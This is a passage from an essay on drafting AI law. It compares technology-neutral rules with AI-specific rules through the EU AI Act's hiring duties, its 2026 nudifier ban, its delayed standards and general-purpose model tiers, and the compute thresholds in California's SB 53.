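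These differences weaken the telecoms argument for neutrality, but they do not show that neutral safety rules fail. The EU's rules on helmets and gloves also protect people from harm, without specifying a material. A separate statute therefore needs a more specific justification.

One possible reason for a separate AI law is a gap in responsibility. A single AI decision may involve a company that trained the model, another that built a product on it and a third that used the product. General law often puts the duty on the company that used the product, which may be the least able to find or fix the fault. The other possible reason is that general law mostly acts after someone has been harmed, and some harms cannot be undone.

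### A biased hiring decision

Suppose a bank ranks applicants for accounting jobs with software trained on its past hiring. The software recommends interviews for 160 of the 800 applicants from the ethnic majority (20%) but only 16 of the 200 from a minority (8%). A well-qualified accountant from the minority gets a rejection email.

EU discrimination law covers this decision whether software, a manager or a committee made it. The accountant can argue that an apparently neutral ranking put members of the minority at a particular disadvantage. If the accountant produces facts that suggest discrimination, the bank must prove that there was none, or that its method was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The bank cannot use the fact that it bought the software from somebody else as a defence. If the claim succeeds, the accountant can receive compensation.

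The accountant would struggle to get the facts, because one rejection email does not show a gap between 20% and 8%. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer, without an interview. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, though a court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything against it. The bank may not know about the gap either if it does not record ethnicity. The software's maker could find the gap by testing, but discrimination law places duties mainly on employers.

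The AI Act puts duties on the provider before the sale. Software that filters or ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system. Its provider must examine the training data for bias likely to lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent that bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. The bank must assign competent people to oversee the software and tell applicants that it uses the software. An applicant significantly affected by the decision can ask the bank to explain the software's role, which could supply some of the facts that Meister lacked.

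The Act also removes an obstacle that a neutral law created. A provider usually needs to know people's ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, but the EU's general privacy law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets providers use sensitive data for this purpose where strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The bank may also run such tests, but this provision does not require it to.

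The high-risk duties start only in December 2027, and software already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers of hiring software assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. The Act does not require equal interview rates or entitle the accountant to damages. None of these duties would apply if the bank's manager had produced the same 20% and 8% interview rates by reading CVs.

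General law can sometimes apply to the maker as well. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. But an applicant had to sue first, and the judge had to interpret "agent" broadly enough to cover a software company. The AI Act's advantage is that the provider knows in advance that it must test for bias. The bank's applicants still need discrimination law for any bias that testing misses.

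### Intimate images and the nudifier ban

A "nudifier" is an AI tool that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. Nudifiers are very easy to use. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service that provides the first few images for free and asks only for an email address. Almost any portrait from the internet will work.

Suppose a man uses AI to turn a colleague's portrait from their employer's website into a sexually explicit image, then posts it on a public forum. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make sharing such images without consent a crime when it is likely to cause the victim serious harm. The directive covers both real and manipulated images, whether they come from AI, Photoshop or a hidden camera. This neutrality works well for a law about sharing because the victim's injury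 is much the same in each case.

However, the directive's offence applies only once he posts the image. By then other people may have copied it, and a conviction won't remove those copies. The offence also doesn't cover the company that sold him the tool.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, tried to measure the problem among members of the European Parliament. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and linked 50, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Many of these links were leftover search results, however, and only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages that placed a link to a nudifier next to the politician's biography or portrait. A law against sharing manipulated images can do little about these pages, because they combine official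 portraits with advertisements.

Legislators added a ban on nudifiers to the AI Act in 2026. The Council and the Parliament introduced the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Parliament approved the wider package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

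The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A company may not supply a system intended to produce such material. It also may not supply a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The European Union lists filtering, training the model to refuse, and detecting abuse as possible precautions. The ban does not cover cartoons or clothing try-on apps that expose nothing intimate.

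Legislators could have restricted the supply of nudifiers without naming AI. They could have banned any product "intended to create realistic nude images of people without their consent", which would also cover a mail-order photo-retouching service. Naming AI therefore adds little for purpose-built nudifiers, but it matters more for general image generators. If the law required safeguards on every tool that people could foreseeably misuse to make such images, the makers of cameras and ordinary photo editors would have to install them too. Naming AI lets the legislature limit the requirement to products that do the skilled part of the forgery for the user.

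The ban on use applies to "deployers" who use a system to make such material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The man with his colleague's portrait would probably fall outside it, so prosecutors would still need the criminal law. The amending regulation leaves criminal prosecution and victims' remedies under national law available, which is the kind of layering Teachout recommends.

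Enforcement will be hard because most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, as Shultz and colleagues found. They want the EU to extend the ban to gateway sites and the misuse of models that anyone can download, and to place duties on app stores and payment providers. These intermediaries are easier to find than an anonymous developer, and a duty on them could be entirely technology-neutral.

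### Questions to settle before naming a technology

It is more useful to ask what a technology has changed than whether the harm is new, though drafters often begin with the second question. That question alone would have left both nudifiers and hiring software to existing law, since people forged nude pictures and employers discriminated long before AI. But nudifiers removed the need for skill, and hiring software let one supplier's mistake affect applicants at many employers at once.

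The drafter next needs to establish who could prevent the harm and whether any existing duty binds them. If a duty already applies, better enforcement may achieve more than a new statute. Otherwise, the drafter can try extending a general duty to them before writing one that names the technology.

The choice also depends on whether the law must prevent harm or can remedy it afterwards. Courts can award lost wages years later, so a remedy after the harm may be tolerable in hiring, provided applicants can get the evidence. It works poorly for a harmful image that strangers have already copied. Even when a rule must apply before harm occurs, the drafter should first try to word it neutrally, and name the technology only if the neutral version would burden many harmless products or miss the dangerous ones.

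Autonomous agents, Pascal's exception, are a harder case. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while carrying out an ordinary task, computer-crime laws may not apply, because they generally require a person who intended the break-in. The developer and the company running the agent could both have prevented it, and either might be liable for negligence, but probably only after a long dispute about what precautions were reasonable. That dispute may be an acceptable way to develop the law when the damage is a day of lost work, but legislators have good reason to specify the precautions beforehand when an agent could shut down a hospital.

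## Drafting and updating a law about AI: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in general, while California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers only the developers of the models trained with the most computing power. The AI Act mostly uses broad wording and leaves technical detail to others, but SB 53 depends on a single technical figure. Both approaches have already caused problems.

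### Broad definition, listed uses, outside standards

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission said it wanted the definition of an AI system to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". But its draft defined AI as software built with techniques on a list that the Commission could update. The list included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. National governments and AI companies pressed for a narrower definition centred on machine learning, so that firms could tell more easily whether the law applied to them.

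Legislators dropped the list and instead defined an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) note that this closely follows a definition agreed at the OECD. They consider it a good example of functional drafting because it applies equally to systems that reason from logical rules and systems that learn from data. The definition covers software that learned from past hiring how to weigh job applicants' marks, but not a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by a formula somebody typed in. The Commission had to issue guidelines for borderline cases.

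Because the definition covers so much, legislators made most duties depend on what a system is for. They banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and required chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and toys. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, policing and migration, though a system that only performs a narrow procedural task can be exempt from the high-risk category. Most other AI, such as a spam filter, carries no new duties.

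The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms. For example, the maker of hiring software must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify whether agreeing with experienced recruiters four times out of five would be enough. Legislators left such detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. If a product follows them, the law presumes that it complies. This is the multi-level legislation that Koops recommends. A company may ignore the standards, but it must then show compliance by its own methods.

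### The late standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act, they missed both that deadline and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

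Companies therefore faced duties that would start in August 2026 without knowing how to test whether they complied. The European Union postponed the duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that the standards were ready, and on these dates at the latest, but legislators preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

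Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that legislators had only gained time. The complaint is fair if, as Raposo thinks, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, since a delay leaves most of those demands in place. But if the main problem was missing standards, the delay gave companies the time they needed. It also hurts job applicants, because makers of hiring software will not have to test for bias until later.

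In this case, writing the lower-level rules took longer than amending the statute. The standards bodies took 41 months to produce one standard, while legislators amended the Act less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025.

The standards bodies also have to settle questions that are partly political. Engineers can explain how to measure the gap between two ethnic groups' interview rates, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations in which industry has strong influence, and critics object that elected representatives have little say in the result. A legislature could avoid some of this problem by making the value judgements in the statute and delegating only the methods of measurement.

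### General-purpose models and the neutrality objection

The 2021 proposal was based on the idea that every AI system has an intended purpose. This doesn't work well for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. One customer may use a language model to suggest recipes and another to rank job applicants. The model's developer intended neither use in particular, and the company selling the hiring software may be unable to inspect the model inside it.

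OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. Meyers and colleagues explain that ChatGPT challenged the assumptions that a system has one purpose and that its seller controls the model inside it. They think legislators could have kept the original design by leaving responsibility with whoever sold the finished system. But sellers argued that they could not answer for faults in someone else's model, and model developers replied that risks arose only once somebody put the model to use. Legislators also came to believe that some risks arose from the models themselves, regardless of how they were used.

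In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed a two-tier regime for these models. They argued that it would breach technology neutrality, since the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They preferred codes of conduct. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, made a similar argument. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, both young companies that develop such models.

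The three governments were right that the new rules would single out one kind of AI. But the technology-neutral alternative would have affected firms unequally, leaving most of the legal responsibility with downstream companies, many of them much smaller than the model developers.

Legislators adopted the two tiers in Articles 51 to 55. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

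The EU AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. This is a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a law applies to a model or presumes it to be risky. Developers can estimate the operations used in the main stage of training a typical language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion word fragments takes about 10^25 operations.

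The Commission later had to clarify which models count as general-purpose. Its 2025 guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls this an imperfect proxy, and a model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition if it does only a narrow range of tasks.

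A 2025 qualitative study of nine policy documents about the Act, including the final text, concluded that the special rules for general-purpose models had made it more future-proof. According to the study, an Act limited to listed uses would have been badly out of date, and departing from technology neutrality widened the Act's scope. The study compared how EU institutions, companies and civil society groups used the ideas of neutrality and future-proofing. Companies tended to stress room for innovation, while civil society groups stressed a law that would last.

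All nine documents mention neutrality or future-proofing, so they are good evidence of how people argued, but not of how well the Act works. The conclusion about scope is still convincing, because model developers would have had few duties of their own without the special rules. It is less convincing for the 10^25 figure, which can go out of date even if general-purpose models remain a useful legal category.

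### A fixed picture of who does what

Meyers and colleagues also criticise the Act for assuming one fixed AI value chain, from a model's developer to the company that builds a system on it and then to the user. In practice, developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, products combine several models, and cloud platforms offer many models made by others. An AI agent may also take on tasks that nobody listed when it was sold.

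EU telecoms law had a similar problem. The 2002 framework defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals. This definition named no technology, but it fit companies that ran their own networks and excluded many internet services that did the same job for customers. The network operators complained about unequal treatment until the EU changed the definition.

The AI Act leaves gaps in what companies must tell each other. If hiring software uses a model below the systemic-risk tier and starts rejecting qualified applicants, the Act does not generally require the model's developer to report the incident or pass on what it knows about similar failures elsewhere. The platform that hosts the model has hardly any duties. Meyers and colleagues recommend general duties to share information after a product is on sale, regardless of how the companies involved are related to each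 other.

They accept that before a sale it can be useful to make one company primarily responsible. This concession is important because when every company shares a duty, each can easily blame the others. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, were among those that supported the project or contributed to it, and they have an interest in how the law divides these duties, but the gap in incident reporting is real.

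### SB 53's single figure

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the same developer. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer".

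Some duties apply to the company as a whole. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and must not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Other duties apply each time a developer releases a new frontier model. It must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must also include a summary of its risk assessments.

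A large company might train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later release a more capable one that needed only 6 × 10^25. The company would still be a frontier developer and would have to keep its risk plan. But the plan would not have to cover the second model, the company would not need a release report for it, and it would have to report only incidents involving frontier models. A different company that had trained only the second model would have no obligations under SB 53, however dangerous the model was.

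This is a realistic case. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, cited a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. A reply noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26. Anthropic could therefore remain a frontier developer while many of its models fall outside the duties on individual releases.

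### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 10^25 after about 15 months. New models with that capability would fall below SB 53's threshold almost immediately, and would start to fall below a threshold of 10^25 around April 2027.

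Efficiency may improve more slowly. OpenAI researchers found that in image recognition it doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes 3.32 doublings, or about 53 months, and a threshold of 10^25 would cover the capability until about June 2030. A legislature could then review the figure every few years, but at the faster rate even an annual review might come too late. The faster rate is safer to plan for because it comes from more recent and more general models. Another reason is that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

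Cheaper computing also pushes more ordinary models above any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. These forecasts may be too high, since McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic uses. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But raising it exempts more of the efficient models.

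Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But developers usually keep their training figures secret, so a company might not know what the current record is. Because the threshold is still based on computing, it can also miss a model that gets unusual capability from a small training run.

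### Ways to correct the figure

The AI Act provides three ways to correct its 10^25 threshold. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which alters certain details of a law without a new legislative procedure, though Parliament or the Council can block it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include test results and the number of business users. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

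Designation is particularly useful because it lets the Commission deal with one unusually capable model without drawing in hundreds of others. However, the Commission first has to learn about the model, and providers do not have to notify it of models below the threshold. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission, but only once they have noticed the danger.

Other parts of the AI Act are harder to change. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed there. It cannot add to the list of banned practices, so the nudifier ban required an amending regulation.

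California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. The definitions change only if the legislature passes an amendment. This keeps elected representatives in control, which Ohm would welcome, but nobody can bring an individual dangerous model under the law while they deliberate.

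### Computing power or capability

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter, where a large training run triggers notification and closer examination. The results help determine what safeguards the developer needs. Developers can estimate how much compute a run will use before training starts, while they can still plan their safety work. A high threshold also spares most small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless.

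Capability tests more directly measure what legislators are worried about. If legislators fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators can test whether it gives such help, and the result stays relevant even if training becomes more efficient. But evaluators can test the finished model only after training, and the result may depend on how hard they try to draw out the ability. If the law applied only to models that failed a test, every developer would also have to run the test to find out whether the law applied.

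A test score written into a statute can also go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations does not, but it doesn't reflect what the model learns in later training, including much of its skill at coding and science.

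Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposes a rule that combines compute and financial thresholds. It would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the same conditions. McCandlish says the lower compute threshold may affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

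The technology investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that a bill circulating in Congress, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his concern that a threshold of 10^25 would come to cover much smaller startups. He is probably right that many more companies will train models of that size, but most startups would still be exempt if the bill includes the revenue and spending conditions. Those conditions would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, even if its training run exceeded the threshold.
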